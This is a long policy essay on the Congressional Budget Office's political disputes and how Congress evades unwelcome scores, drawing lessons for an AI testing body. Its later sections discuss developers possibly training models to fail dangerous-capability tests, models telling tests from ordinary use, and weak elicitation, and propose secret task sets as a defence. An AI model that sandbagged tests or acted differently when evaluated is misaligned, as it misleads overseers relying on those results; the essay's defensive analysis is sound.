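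A year later the parties had switched roles. Clinton's health plan would have created regional alliances through which many Americans would buy insurance, with employers paying part of the premium. The administration argued that these payments were private, because requiring a company to buy something is not a tax. The CBO decided that they belonged in the federal budget, because the government would be compelling people to pay for a government programme. It also concluded that the plan would increase the deficit, which the administration had said the plan would reduce.

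The director, Robert Reischauer, was a Democrat who had advised Michael Dukakis's 1988 presidential campaign, and a friend said he strongly believed in health reform. He told the House Ways and Means Committee that he had "a great sense of foreboding" about how people would use his report. A White House aide had already called it "nuts" to let budget experts turn a national debate into an argument about accounting rules. Domenici, by then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, praised Reischauer for saying what he believed.

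Congress never passed the plan, so nobody could check the estimate. Joyce accepts that the decision on the alliances helped opponents argue against the plan. He blames Clinton more, for insisting on sending Congress a complete bill instead of writing one with its members.

Republicans won both chambers that November and soon replaced Reischauer, but they kept using the CBO's numbers. During the budget fight of late 1995, they insisted that Clinton balance the budget by the CBO's estimates, while Rivlin, by then Clinton's budget director, defended the administration's own. A newspaper report collected in The New Republic's *Golden Memories Of The 1995 Budget Dispute* noted that Rivlin had challenged Reagan's optimism but now seemed more optimistic herself.

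### The Affordable Care Act

In July 2009 Douglas Elmendorf, whom Democrats had appointed six months earlier, told senators that the health bills under discussion would not slow the growth of federal health spending. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, suggested that he run for Congress. President Obama then invited Elmendorf to a meeting at the White House with other economists. Republicans complained about the meeting, much as Domenici and Hollings had complained about Rivlin's.

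Democrats kept revising the bills. Peter Orszag had left the CBO to run Obama's budget office. According to Government Executive, he later told the 40th anniversary panel that his staff at the budget office had tried to predict how the CBO would treat parts of the reform. In March 2010 the CBO estimated that the final legislation would reduce deficits by $143 billion over ten years.

Opponents now suspected that the office had helped Democrats reach their target. At the Brookings event, Joyce called this evidence circumstantial. Committee staff exchange drafts with the analysts and revise a large bill until its cost fits, so the final score will often be close to the target even if the analysts are neutral. But the same exchanges would also give a biased analyst many chances to help, so this argument shows only that a convenient score is weak evidence of bias. Joyce also pointed out that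 other sponsors had accused the CBO of setting its cost estimates too high, most recently over a veterans' health bill in 2014.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, made a better criticism in the New York Times. He argued that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion once he removed savings he thought Congress would never carry out and added costs it had left out of the bill. He said the analysts had to take the bill as written, so its drafters could write one that scored well. He did not accuse the analysts of favouritism.

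Nobody can observe what deficits would have been without the law. Its insurance provisions cost the government less than the CBO had expected in 2010, largely because fewer people used them.

### The House health bill of 2017

On 24 May 2017 the CBO estimated that a House-passed bill to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act would leave 23 million more people without insurance after ten years. Mick Mulvaney, President Trump's budget director, asked in an interview whether the CBO had outlived its usefulness, and suggested that its staff favoured requiring people to buy insurance. Econofact's *Has the day of the Congressional Budget Office come and gone?* (2017) argued that the charge was unconvincing because Republicans had appointed the CBO's director, Keith Hall, only two years earlier. But Hall's appointment is better evidence against bias on his part than against bias among his analysts.

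In June the administration's own actuary at the Medicare agency, who held Richard Foster's old post, estimated that the number of uninsured people would rise by about 13 million, which did little to reassure the bill's supporters. This was a serious rival estimate from career experts, and its difference from the CBO's shows how much such numbers depend on assumptions about who would drop their insurance.

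Eight former CBO directors, appointed by both parties, wrote to congressional leaders in July 2017 to protest attempts to discredit the office. Days later, four House Republicans moved to abolish its Budget Analysis Division, as Government Executive's *House Lawmakers to CBO Analysts* (2017) reported. The division prepared the CBO's cost estimates and had 89 employees, about a third of the office's staff. The sponsors used the Holman rule, a procedure from the 1870s that lets members single out federal jobs in a spending bill. The House had revived the rule that year, and Federal News Network reported that this was the first attempt to use it since.

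Scott Perry, one of the sponsors of the proposed CBO staff cuts, openly connected them with the health bill. He said they were relevant "with the scoring coming out", according to The Daily Herald's *House to vote on CBO staff cuts because AHCA score flawed*.

Members had filed three versions of the amendment, which the R Street Institute (2017), a free-market think tank, described in a letter to the House. Mark Meadows wanted to abolish the division and have the CBO collect estimates from four think tanks, two on the right and two on the left or centre. His amendment did not reach a vote. Think tanks lack the CBO's access to agency data, and nobody can require them to score routine bills on a deadline.

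The House voted on the other two amendments on 26 July:

- Perry proposed cutting the CBO's funding by 50.4 percent. The House rejected this by 314 votes to 107, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 216 to House Bill 3219* (2017).
- Morgan Griffith proposed abolishing the Budget Analysis Division and giving its duties to the director's office. The House rejected this by 309 votes to 116, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 217 to House Bill 3219* (2017).

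Perry chose the percentage for his proposed cut to match what he said was the CBO's error in predicting how many people would gain insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *A Dangerous Effort to Undermine the Work of the Congressional Budget Office* calculated that the cut would have reduced the office's budget from $48.5 million to $23 million.

Democrats defended the office loudly. John Yarmuth, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, called it "our impartial referee" in a floor speech recorded in Vote Smart's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2018* (2017). The Republican chairs' defense mattered more because they had supported the health bill. Ways and Means Chairman Kevin Brady and the committee's senior Democrat, Richard Neal, signed a letter telling colleagues that Congress could not do its work without the CBO's analysis.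 Budget Committee Chairwoman Diane Black opposed Griffith's amendment and promised hearings on improving the CBO's models instead. The Hill's *CBO survives two House amendments targeting funding* quotes both chairs.

The CBO was less safe than the margins suggest. The Daily Torch (2017), a blog that supported Griffith, counted 120 Republicans who joined every voting Democrat against his amendment. All 116 votes for it therefore came from Republicans, so the majority party split almost evenly. If Black and Brady had stayed silent, most Republicans might have voted to abolish the division.

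The health bill failed in the Senate two days after the vote, and its effect on coverage remains unknown. Congress gave the CBO about $50 million for 2018, slightly more than the House bill had provided.

### The tax and spending law of 2025

On 4 June 2025 the CBO estimated that the House version of the Republicans' tax and spending bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. According to *Checking the Scorekeepers*, an article in the libertylensecon newsletter, opponents cited the estimate in calls to "kill the bill", and it contributed to President Trump's falling-out with Elon Musk. Many Republicans dismissed the estimate because they distrusted the people who produced it.

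The White House said the bill would cut deficits by $1.4 trillion, a figure that relied on a baseline in which expiring tax cuts continued anyway. Trump said Democrats controlled the CBO and accused it of deliberately assuming weak growth of 1.8 percent a year. His press secretary attacked CBO employees' political donations. Some of this criticism was misdirected, because most of the bill's cost was lost tax revenue, and the CBO was required to use the Joint Committee on Taxation's estimate of that loss.

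The bill became law in July, and the CBO put the cost of the final version at $3.4 trillion. The economy has so far grown faster than the CBO had assumed and much more slowly than the White House had predicted, but two years of growth is too little to judge an estimate that depends on ten years of revenue.

The CBO's most visible defenders this time were Democrats who opposed the bill and quoted the score against it, so their support was weak evidence of trust in the office. The attacks did the CBO little harm. Swagel kept his job despite the resolution to remove him, and Congress raised the office's 2026 funding by $4.75 million.

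When Democrats held both chambers under President Biden, some of them also talked privately about replacing the director, Swagel, with an economist more sympathetic to their goals, according to a Mother Jones report discussed in LegBranch's *If you don't like the score, play better*. They didn't replace him, and in 2023 the Democratic chairman of the Senate Budget Committee joined in recommending him for another term.

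### Where the critics are right

Perry's complaint about insurance had some basis. In 2010 analysts expected about 21 million people to get coverage through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces by 2016, and only about half that many did. The CBO's defenders replied that the Supreme Court had changed the law in 2012 by letting states refuse to expand Medicaid. The ruling explains why Medicaid covered fewer people than expected, but not the marketplace shortfall, because some people who would have had Medicaid got marketplace coverage instead. Marketplace enrollment fell short partly because employers kept insuring workers whom the analysts had expected to switch.

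The CBO made a second error in the same direction. It had projected that abolishing the penalty for going without insurance, as Congress did in late 2017, would leave 13 million more people uninsured by 2027. National Taxpayers Union's *Building on CBO's Transparency Progress* (2021) cites government data showing that more people chose to go without insurance, but only a fraction of the number projected. The CBO seems to have overestimated how much the penalty influenced people. This evidence partly supports Mulvaney's earlier accusation that the CBO's staff had too much faith in the requirement to buy insurance, but it doesn't show that politics caused the mistake.

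Griffith gave a different example, a sale of broadband spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry wireless internet traffic. He said that the CBO had expected the sale to raise nothing for the government and that it had raised $40 billion (The Washington Times, 2017).

The CBO's largest error on growth helped Republicans. In 2001 it projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, which made it easier for President George W. Bush to argue for tax cuts, but the surpluses never came. In 2025 Republicans complained that the CBO had underestimated revenue after their 2017 tax law by about $1.5 trillion. They were right about the gap, but high inflation after the pandemic accounts for much of it, and the analysts could not have foreseen that in 2018.

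The CBO's tariff estimates have embarrassed it by proving both too low and too high. Its January 2025 projection missed most of that year's tariff revenue. In August it estimated that the new tariffs would reduce deficits by about $4 trillion over ten years, but by November it had cut the figure to $3 trillion, after tariff rates changed and new data came in. An estimate that changes this much in three months is of limited use, but analysts can't do much better when a president can change the rates overnight.

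The charge that the CBO's staff are biased is the hardest to settle. Critics can count political donations, which may well show that employees lean Democratic, as many Washington economists probably do. The CBO can point to its hiring rules and to directors from both parties, but neither proves that an analyst's opinions never affect an assumption.

The errors themselves are better evidence. The 2001 surplus projections helped a Republican president, while the high estimate for the Medicare drug benefit made a Republican law look too expensive. The marketplace error made Obama's law look more effective but also more costly. A strong political bias should produce a more consistent pattern. In a 2017 University of Chicago survey, leading economists broadly agreed that the office's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals. A small bias could still escape notice, especially in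 health policy, where both errors on insurance coverage overstated how many people would be insured because of the Affordable Care Act.

Some criticism from the left is about the CBO's power more than bias. The American Prospect objects that a score can determine whether a bill survives, even though the score measures only the bill's effect on the budget. CBO analysts can't fix that, because Congress decides how much weight to give a score.

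Critics also had a fair complaint about access. The National Taxpayers Union recalls that ordinary members could not find out how analysts had reached an estimate, because the CBO dealt mainly with the Budget Committee chairs. The amendments failed, but the office's opponents did get some of what they wanted. The hearings after the 2017 fight were among the first devoted to the CBO since 1974.

### Who protected the office, and why

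In four of the six disputes, the estimate hurt the party the director came from. This made it implausible to accuse the director of favoring that party, but it also meant the director needed help from people who had reason to be angry. Penner recalled that when he ran the office, lawmakers occasionally threatened to cut its funding, but he "only got shouted at about three times".

The Budget Committees gave the CBO its most useful help. According to a Brookings summary of Joyce's work, their leaders came to believe that a credible CBO served their own interests. If members stopped believing the scores, the committees would have trouble enforcing any budget, and Congress would have to argue with the president using his numbers. Dan Crippen, the director from 1999 to 2003, made a similar point to an angry committee chairman who said he could always choose a different restaurant. Crippen replied,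 "Mr. Chairman, you are part owner of this restaurant."

This interest has limits, and a chair may protect the people who produce an estimate but refuse to be bound by it. Domenici could defend Rivlin in 1981 and still vote for Reagan's budget, because her forecast didn't stop the tax cut. In 2025 a strict reading of the score could have stopped the majority's most important bill, and the Senate Budget Committee's chairman used a different baseline.

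Many of the CBO's critics had praised it earlier or relied on it later. Tom Price, who chaired the House Budget Committee in 2015, told the office on its 40th anniversary that members had "the greatest amount of respect" for its work. Two years later, as Trump's health secretary, he strenuously rejected its estimates of the Republican health bills. Newt Gingrich called the CBO a "reactionary socialist institution" in 2011, although Holtz-Eakin told Statecraft that Gingrich had praised its work to him. In 2025, administration officials approvingly quoted the CBO's August estimate of tariff revenue, two months after Trump accused the office of working for Democrats.

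Politicians' selective use of CBO scores protects the office, even if it looks hypocritical. Those who expect to need a favourable score next year have a reason not to destroy the office this year. Brendan Boyle may soon show whether this holds for Democrats. He used the CBO's estimate of the Iran war against Trump in September 2026, and if he becomes chairman of the House Budget Committee in January as expected, he will have to decide how to respond when a score hurts his own party's bill.

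### What a testing body could prepare

A new testing body will have no 40-year record and no former directors from both parties to sign a letter defending it, so it should write its standard reply to criticism before it has anything to defend. The reply should identify the disputed assumption and show how much it affects the result. Rivlin's testimony on the energy plan did this well. She traced the gap between the estimates to coal and tax credits, which let Carter's officials argue about the coal assumption specifically.

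Suppose testers report that a model broke into 14 of 40 simulated networks, and the company answers that real networks have security staff who would notice. The testers could repeat the test with monitoring software. If the model then broke into 9, they would reply that the company's objection was correct and accounts for 5 of the networks, but that 9 remain. The testers should send such a reply within a day or two, or give a date for the new result if they need to repeat the test. The reply should never discuss the company's motives. The testers should respond the same way when a safety campaigner says the test was too easy.

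Holtz-Eakin advised his staff to ignore the "professional whiners" who complain about one decision to influence the next, as basketball players do with a referee. That is good advice for telephone calls, but a testing body can't always tell a whiner from someone who has found a mistake. It therefore needs a public correction process that treats both alike:

- Anyone may report an error, and the testers post the report online within two working days, with dangerous details removed.
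- Someone who did not work on the test decides within 20 working days whether the result has to change.
- The original result stays public during the review, with a note that a challenge is pending.
- The testers publish every decision with reasons, including those that reject the complaint.

Companies with large legal departments could flood the process with complaints, so the testing body may have to combine similar ones. It should still correct its own mistakes without waiting for a complaint. In the Congressional Budget Office's analysis of Reagan's budget for 1983, a correction notice replaced two sentences that gave the gap between the office's deficit estimates and the administration's. The corrected gap grew from $12.5 billion in 1982 to $54.3 billion in 1985. The office was publicly fighting over these same numbers, and a hostile reader could have used the notice against it, but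 hiding the mistake would have given that reader much stronger grounds for attack.

The testing body should also find defenders in both parties before it reports its first bad result. Republicans Ted Budd and Jay Obernolte and Democrats Ro Khanna and Lori Trahan are obvious candidates, since all four have taken an interest in CAISI's work or its legal basis. The body's head could show them an invented result that embarrasses a company they like and ask what they would need to know before defending it. It would be even better if they signed a joint statement promising to judge tests by their published methods. If one of them refused, the head would learn before a real dispute that this legislator might not defend the body.

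These allies will also want to know about private contacts with the companies. Rivlin took both committees' economists to Stockman's office and still got into trouble with the senators, who feared collusion and thought the meeting looked bad. Testers have to meet developers far more often than she met Stockman. The testing body should tell the senior members of both parties in advance about any meeting between its head and a company's executives, and publish a monthly list of these meetings.

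Members of Congress could do less to defend CAISSI than Domenici did for Rivlin, because the White House could dismiss its head without their approval. The Senate confirmed Erika McEntarfer to lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics with 86 votes, and the White House still dismissed her. Lawmakers could, however, hold a hearing, demand the unpublished result, and refuse to fund a replacement programme that hides its findings.

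They will be more willing to do this for a body they already use. Black and Brady disliked the health score, but their committees needed other CBO estimates all the time. A testing body could start building the same dependence with small, practical work, such as telling a committee whether a model a federal agency wants to buy can do what its seller claims.

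## Ways round an unwelcome estimate

Committees that depend on the CBO have good reason to preserve it, but they can still get around an estimate they dislike. Congress has changed the rules for making estimates, measured a bill against a different baseline, voted before the CBO released its score, and written bills to score well. It can do all of this without dismissing the director or altering a figure, so the CBO can do its job properly and still have no effect on the vote.

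### Changing the estimating rules

On 6 January 2015, the day Republicans took control of both chambers, the House adopted a rule on dynamic scoring. It required the CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) to count the effects of "major legislation" on the whole economy (Congressional Record, 2015). A bill was major if it would change spending or revenue by at least 0.25 percent of GDP in any year, about $45 billion at the time. Committee leaders could also designate smaller bills as major, but the rule exempted annual appropriations. According to the Tax Policy Center, Paul Ryan, the incoming chairman of the House tax committee, said only three bills in the previous Congress would have qualified.

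*Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch and Gravelle, 2023) sets out the arguments for and against dynamic scoring. Supporters say that leaving out effects such as the tax on extra hours people work after a cut in the tax on wages discards useful information and makes policies meant to encourage growth look too expensive. They also find it odd to ignore a bill's economic effects before the vote, since the CBO builds them into the next baseline once the bill becomes law.

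Opponents reply that the effects are too uncertain. In 2014 JCT staff ran one tax reform plan through two kinds of model and got economic effects ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 percent. The CBO's analysis of the president's budget for 2017 produced 16 estimates of its effect on GDP, from 0.7 to 2.8 percent. Somebody has to pick one number from the range, and politicians can then fight over that choice too.

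The 2015 rule also led to less disclosure, which neither side had asked for. JCT staff had previously shown results from several models. Once they had to supply a single figure, they published a weighted average without the separate results. For the 2017 tax law they gave three models weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent, and a year later they used 40, 30 and 30. If, for example, the models had predicted growth of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, the new weights alone would have raised the average from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. JCT may have had good reasons for the change, but readers couldn't tell how much it affected the estimate.

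In The Conversation's *‘Truth is our only refuge’*, an economist who had worked with the CBO under five directors objected to the rule. The economist argued that standard models would show only small effects from dynamic scoring, but that forcing a method on a director who thought it flawed set a dangerous precedent. So far the precedent has done limited damage. In *The House's New Rule on Dynamic Scoring*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget expected the House to use the new figures to enforce its budget rules, but Lynch and Gravelle found that Congress had used dynamic estimates only for information. The House let the rule lapse in 2019 under Democrats and restored it in 2023 under Republicans. It carried its existing rules over again in *H. Res. 5* (2025).

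The House's rule made analysts count growth but left them to estimate how much there would be, and in 2025 it produced an answer its supporters can't have wanted. The conventional score of that year's House tax and spending bill was $2.4 trillion in added deficits, and Fortune (2025) reported that the dynamic score was $2.8 trillion. Stronger growth would reduce deficits by $85 billion before interest, according to CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*. But the bill would also raise interest rates, adding $441 billion to the cost of debt the government already expected to owe. The gap was smaller for the final law, where CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* put the added cost of the economic effects at $125 billion through 2034.

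The CBO's best defence against a rule like this is to publish the conventional and dynamic figures together, with the results from each model. It has already explained how its economists estimated the 2025 law's effects, though seven months after the law passed (CBO, 2026). Similarly, the office supplies the interest cost of new debt separately when Congress asks. Official scores leave this cost out, and CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that only the Budget Committees can order a change for enforcement purposes.

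### Choosing another baseline

The 2017 tax law set most of its tax cuts for individuals to expire at the end of 2025, so the 2017 score included almost no cost for them after that date. CRFB's *Senators Push Back Against Current Policy Gimmick* reports that five Democratic senators later argued that the drafters had done this to keep the law within a $1.5 trillion limit on new deficits.

In 2025 Republicans wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent. Lindsey Graham, the Senate Budget Committee's chairman, decided to measure the bill against a current-policy baseline. CBO followed his instruction in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of an Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2025) and assumed that 26 provisions of the 2017 law would continue even without the bill.

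Suppose that in one year income tax would raise $3,000 billion if the cuts expired on schedule and $2,750 billion if they continued. A bill continues them and adds a small new cut, so the government collects $2,740 billion. The bill costs $260 billion measured against current law but only $10 billion measured against current policy, although taxpayers pay the same amount in both cases.

In June 2025 the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the cost of the Senate's tax provisions against current law, in a table marked "very preliminary" (JCT 2025), and against current policy (JCT 2025). The costs below cover the ten years to 2034.

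| Provision | Cost against current law | Cost against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income tax rates | $2,203 billion | $83 billion |
| Larger standard deduction | $1,385 billion | $165 billion |
| Larger child tax credit | $817 billion | $124 billion |
| Deduction for business income | $737 billion | $6 billion |
| New tax break for overtime pay | $89 billion | $89 billion |

About $2,120 billion of the $2,203 billion in the first row is the cost of continuing the lower rates. The current-policy baseline already includes that cost, so only the $83 billion for making the rates more generous remains. The overtime break costs the same in both columns because it was new and neither baseline included it.

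Graham's choice mattered because of the Byrd Rule, which limits what a reconciliation bill like the Republicans' can contain. Reconciliation lets a simple majority of the Senate pass a budget bill without facing a filibuster. Joyce (2024), in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*, describes how it grew from a minor part of the budget process into the main way for a majority to make large changes. Brookings explains that, under the Byrd Rule, such a bill may not add to deficits beyond the ten-year period unless 60 senators waive the rule. With current law as the baseline, Republicans would have had to pay for a permanent extension or let the cuts expire again, but the extension could be permanent under a current-policy baseline because it then added nothing to later deficits.

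There is a case for the switch. Senator Mike Crapo, who took over the Senate's tax committee that year, argued that keeping the tax code as it is should not count as a cost (the Tax Foundation describes his position). The rules for spending support his argument. As Lynch and Gravelle explain, the CBO's baseline generally assumes that an expiring benefit programme will continue if it spends more than $50 million a year. Congress can therefore extend such a programme at no apparent cost, while extending an expiring tax cut counts as a cost.

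That is inconsistent, and Congress could reasonably fix it for future laws. But if the same rule had applied in 2017, the original score would have been based on permanent cuts and far above $1.5 trillion. By changing the baseline between the two bills, Republicans avoided counting most of the cost of the cuts after 2025 in either score.

Graham had legal authority, or at least a good argument for it. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, cited the section of the Budget Act that lets the Budget Committees determine estimates, according to The Hill's *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule*. ArcaMax reported that Thune also quoted a 2022 report, awkward for Democrats, in which Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff said the chair "makes the call on questions of numbers". Some Republicans were still uneasy. Bill Cassidy argued with Graham on the Senate floor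 about breaking with past practice, though he voted for the budget plan.

The CBO's response is a good model for any office in this position. On 28 June it produced the estimate Graham wanted, and the next day it produced one against its own baseline. Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for written answers about the tax section. Swagel (2025) replied in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* that the section would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over ten years and increase them afterwards too. A footnote gave the result on the Senate's baseline, a $0.3 trillion reduction in deficits, and Swagel did not call either baseline wrong.

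Publishing both figures did not stop the bill, which the Senate passed on 1 July. But the more favourable figure gained little acceptance outside the Senate. The final law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits on one baseline and cut them by $366 billion on the other, and even the conservative Washington Examiner put the larger figure in its headline (*CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*).

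An older JCT practice would make the choice of baseline even harder to hide. JCT explained in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren that when members had asked for an estimate against current policy, its staff had shown the cost of continuing the policy separately from the cost of changing it. Under that practice, the entry for income tax rates would read "$2,120 billion to continue, $83 billion to expand".

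### Voting before the score arrives

In March 2017 the CBO estimated that an early draft of the House health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured after ten years. Members then added an amendment that let states waive some insurance rules, including protections for people with existing illnesses. The House passed the bill on 4 May by 217 votes to 213, without a CBO estimate of the final version, which came 20 days later.

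The CBO's figure of 23 million was close to its earlier one and can hardly have surprised members. But the CBO also now estimated that about a sixth of the population lived in places where the waivers would make the individual insurance market unstable from 2020. Members would have wanted to know that, especially those from states likely to ask for a waiver.

House leaders held the vote without the score, but they waited for it before sending the bill to the Senate, because a reconciliation bill has to meet a savings target. If the bill had missed the target, the House might have had to vote again.

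In 2025 the House also passed the tax and spending bill before it had the dynamic estimate that its own rule calls for. It voted on 22 May, and the estimate came out on 17 June. This didn't break the rule, which applies only as far as is practicable, and analysts need time to model a whole economy.

Most cases get less attention. Joyce reported that a quarter of formal estimates were late, which comes to about 73 bills in a single year. A bill that goes to the floor without a committee vote needs no formal estimate.

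The CBO can't delay a vote, but it could print two extra dates on every late estimate: when its analysts received the final text and when the vote took place. Text that arrived the night before the vote would mean the leaders were in a hurry, while text that arrived six weeks before would mean the CBO was slow. A year of such dates would largely show which explanation is more common.

### Writing the bill to suit the estimator

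Drafters can lower a bill's ten-year cost estimate by ending a provision early. The 2025 tax break for overtime pay expires at the end of 2028. JCT estimated that it would cost $89 billion in total, including about $23 billion in fiscal 2028, $8 billion in 2029 and nothing after that. If Congress extends it and the annual cost stays at the 2028 level, a rough calculation puts the ten-year total at nearly $220 billion. CRFB's *Permanent House Tax Cuts Come with $5.2 Trillion Price Tag* reported that extending all the temporary tax provisions in the House version of the bill would have added nearly $1.5 trillion to its cost.

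Drafters can get a similar result by delaying the expensive part of a law. The Affordable Care Act's main insurance subsidies began in 2014, so its first ten-year estimate, for 2010 to 2019, included only six years of them. The law also created a voluntary insurance scheme for long-term care. People would have to pay premiums for five years before they could claim, so the scheme would take in far more than it paid out over the ten years. It accounted for about $70 billion of the $143 billion in deficit reduction that the CBO expected from the law. The Obama administration abandoned the scheme in 2011 because it could not find a way to make it pay for itself, and Congress repealed it before anyone had enrolled.

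A late start can have an innocent explanation. For example, states needed time to set up insurance marketplaces. The estimate can show how the delay affects the total, but not the motive for it.

Drafters also fit bills to the CBO's known assumptions. In 2009 senators considered making health insurers spend at least 90 percent of premiums on care or refund the difference. The CBO warned that this requirement, combined with the rest of the bill, would make private insurance so tightly controlled that it belonged in the federal budget, which would have made the bill look far larger. The final law set the requirement at 80 or 85 percent, depending on the type of plan. The warning, which rested on a rule about what counts as government spending, probably reduced some policyholders' refunds.

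The CBO has to score the text it receives, but it can still show what the text leaves out. It already gives costs year by year, so a careful reader can see when a provision ends. It could make this harder to miss by putting a second total on the first page whenever an early end or a late start changes the cost by, say, a quarter. This total would give the cost of a temporary provision if Congress extended it, or the cost of a delayed provision over its first ten years of full operation.

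### A redefined danger threshold

An AI company or a government department can get round an unwelcome test result in similar ways. In the invented example, the model broke into 14 of 40 simulated networks, and the department's limit was 10. If the department raised the limit to 15, the model would no longer need extra safeguards, even though the testers' report would still be accurate.

Companies have changed their own limits and requirements shortly before or after releasing models. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework it uses to decide which models are dangerous. It stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category and announced that it might relax its own safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The next month, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to the model. The standard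 no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights.

In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, disagreed about what an existing rule meant. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking its commitments. It said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

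No public evidence shows that any of these companies changed or interpreted a rule to escape a particular test result. The companies disclosed the changes, and some may have been sensible. But a reader who sees only the latest version of a framework can't tell that an earlier version would have treated the model differently.

A testing body should therefore judge each model by the limit in force on the day testing began. For a year after a limit changes, its reports should show the result against both the old and new limits, as Swagel did with the two baselines. An entry might read "14 of 40 networks; above the old limit of 10, below the new limit of 15."

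### Weaker elicitation

Testers can also get a lower score by trying less hard. With one hour and $50 of computing per network, instead of eight hours and $300, the invented model might have broken into only 6 networks, which is under the original limit.

In the documented cases, testers had too little time, but there is no proof that anyone intended a low score. In April 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said it had only a short time to examine OpenAI's o3, had used simple supporting software, and expected that more effort would bring out better performance. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days, though the company maintained that its testing was thorough. If an official ordered government testers to use less effort, that would be closer to the House's 2015 rule change, but this remains hypothetical.

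The body should set a standard level of effort once a year and also run every important test at half and double that level. If a model breaks into 9 networks at half effort, 14 at standard and 19 at double, its score is still rising quickly, and 14 clearly understates what a determined attacker could do. If the scores are 13, 14 and 14, the testers have probably come close to the model's limit on that test. Anyone who lowered the standard would have to lower it for every model at once, and the extra runs would show how much the change affected scores.

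### Release before the report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the first document on its safety tests about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking an international commitment on safety testing. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document only in August.

CAISI has published none of its assessments since June 2026, so customers have had to decide whether to use each new American model without seeing what the agency's staff found. Because officials withheld the reports, developers did not have to rush to release a model before its assessment was published.

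A full test can't always finish before a model is released, and delaying every release until it does would require a law. It would be much easier to arrange for the testers to publish a short notice on release day, stating whether they had received the model, which version, when their access began and when they expect to report. If they later found something dangerous, the public would know that the company had released the model before testing was complete. The notice should go out automatically, because an official who can hold back a report could also hold back the notice.

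### Models trained towards known tests

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version ranked second. The public release later ranked about 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper published that April, counted 27 private versions that Meta had tried on the site before the launch.

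Meta wanted a high score, but a developer whose model was being tested for dangerous abilities would want a low one, and could train the model to fail or refuse the tasks it expected the testers to use. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this to a government test. However, a model may behave differently during a test even if nobody intended it to. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes pre-release test results less reliable.

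Testers can look for both problems by randomly dividing the tasks into a set the developer may see and a secret set. Suppose the invented model broke into 3 of 20 networks from the known set and 11 of 20 from the secret one. If the two sets were equally hard for it, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The testers should publish both scores, then repeat the test with new secret tasks on the version customers can buy, using an ordinary account that the company can't recognise as theirs.

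## Why the CBO lasted and the Office of Technology Assessment did not

A testing body also has to survive after publishing results that embarrass people. The CBO has done so for more than 50 years. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology under similar rules, lasted about 21 years before Congress stopped its funding. This suggests that the CBO's design alone doesn't explain why it survived.

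### Explanations for the CBO's survival

Joyce credits the office's leaders more than its rules. He told Congress in 2021 that the office's history was as much about leadership as about budgeting or technical skill. In his account, Alice Rivlin established habits that kept politics out of the analysis, and later directors from both parties maintained them. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, because people tend to call an institution well led once it has succeeded.

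The CBO may also have lasted because Congress can't enforce a budget without a number that everyone uses. From the early 1990s, "pay-as-you-go" (PAYGO) rules required lawmakers to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits, so they began asking the CBO for unofficial estimates before they had finished a bill. Robert Reischauer, the director at the time, recalled that members shelved or rewrote proposals to avoid spoiling the "PAYGO scorecard". *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) cites the law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, who noted that drafters routinely change a bill's text because of its score. In 2021, five House Democrats refused to vote on President Biden's main spending bill until the CBO had scored it, though no House rule required them to wait.

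Congress's rivalry with the president explains why lawmakers wanted the CBO. It does less to explain why the office lasted, because the same rivalry produced OTA, which did not last.

In *Keeping Score* (2021), the political scientist Philip Rocco argues that the CBO endured because it had organised political support and because Congress invested more and more in budget analysis. This made the office hard to abolish, so its critics tried to change its methods or discredit its results instead. Rocco rejects the idea that a reputation for neutral expertise protected the CBO, because Congress has cut back other institutions with similar reputations.

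According to Rocco's article in The Conversation, *Congress is waiting on the CBO for its Build Back Better report*, the Budget Committees relied on the CBO for information that strengthened their own position, so they defended it against the Reagan administration and later against House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Growing deficits then made its work more important. Although he could not take positions on policy, Rudolph Penner felt it was "safe for me to be against deficits". Rocco also found that press mentions of the CBO depend largely on the size of the deficit.

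Rocco writes that Congress frequently slashed the young office's budget, and Reischauer spoke of half a dozen "near-death experiences". The CBO's own figures look milder, since its appropriations were usually 2 to 12 percent below its requests. But people at the CBO who remembered its first decade this way probably did not feel that being established by law protected the office.

These explanations overlap. The Budget Committees would have had little use for an office that produced partisan numbers, so Rivlin's leadership may have made it possible for them to depend on the CBO later.

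### Whether a rival office improved the forecasts

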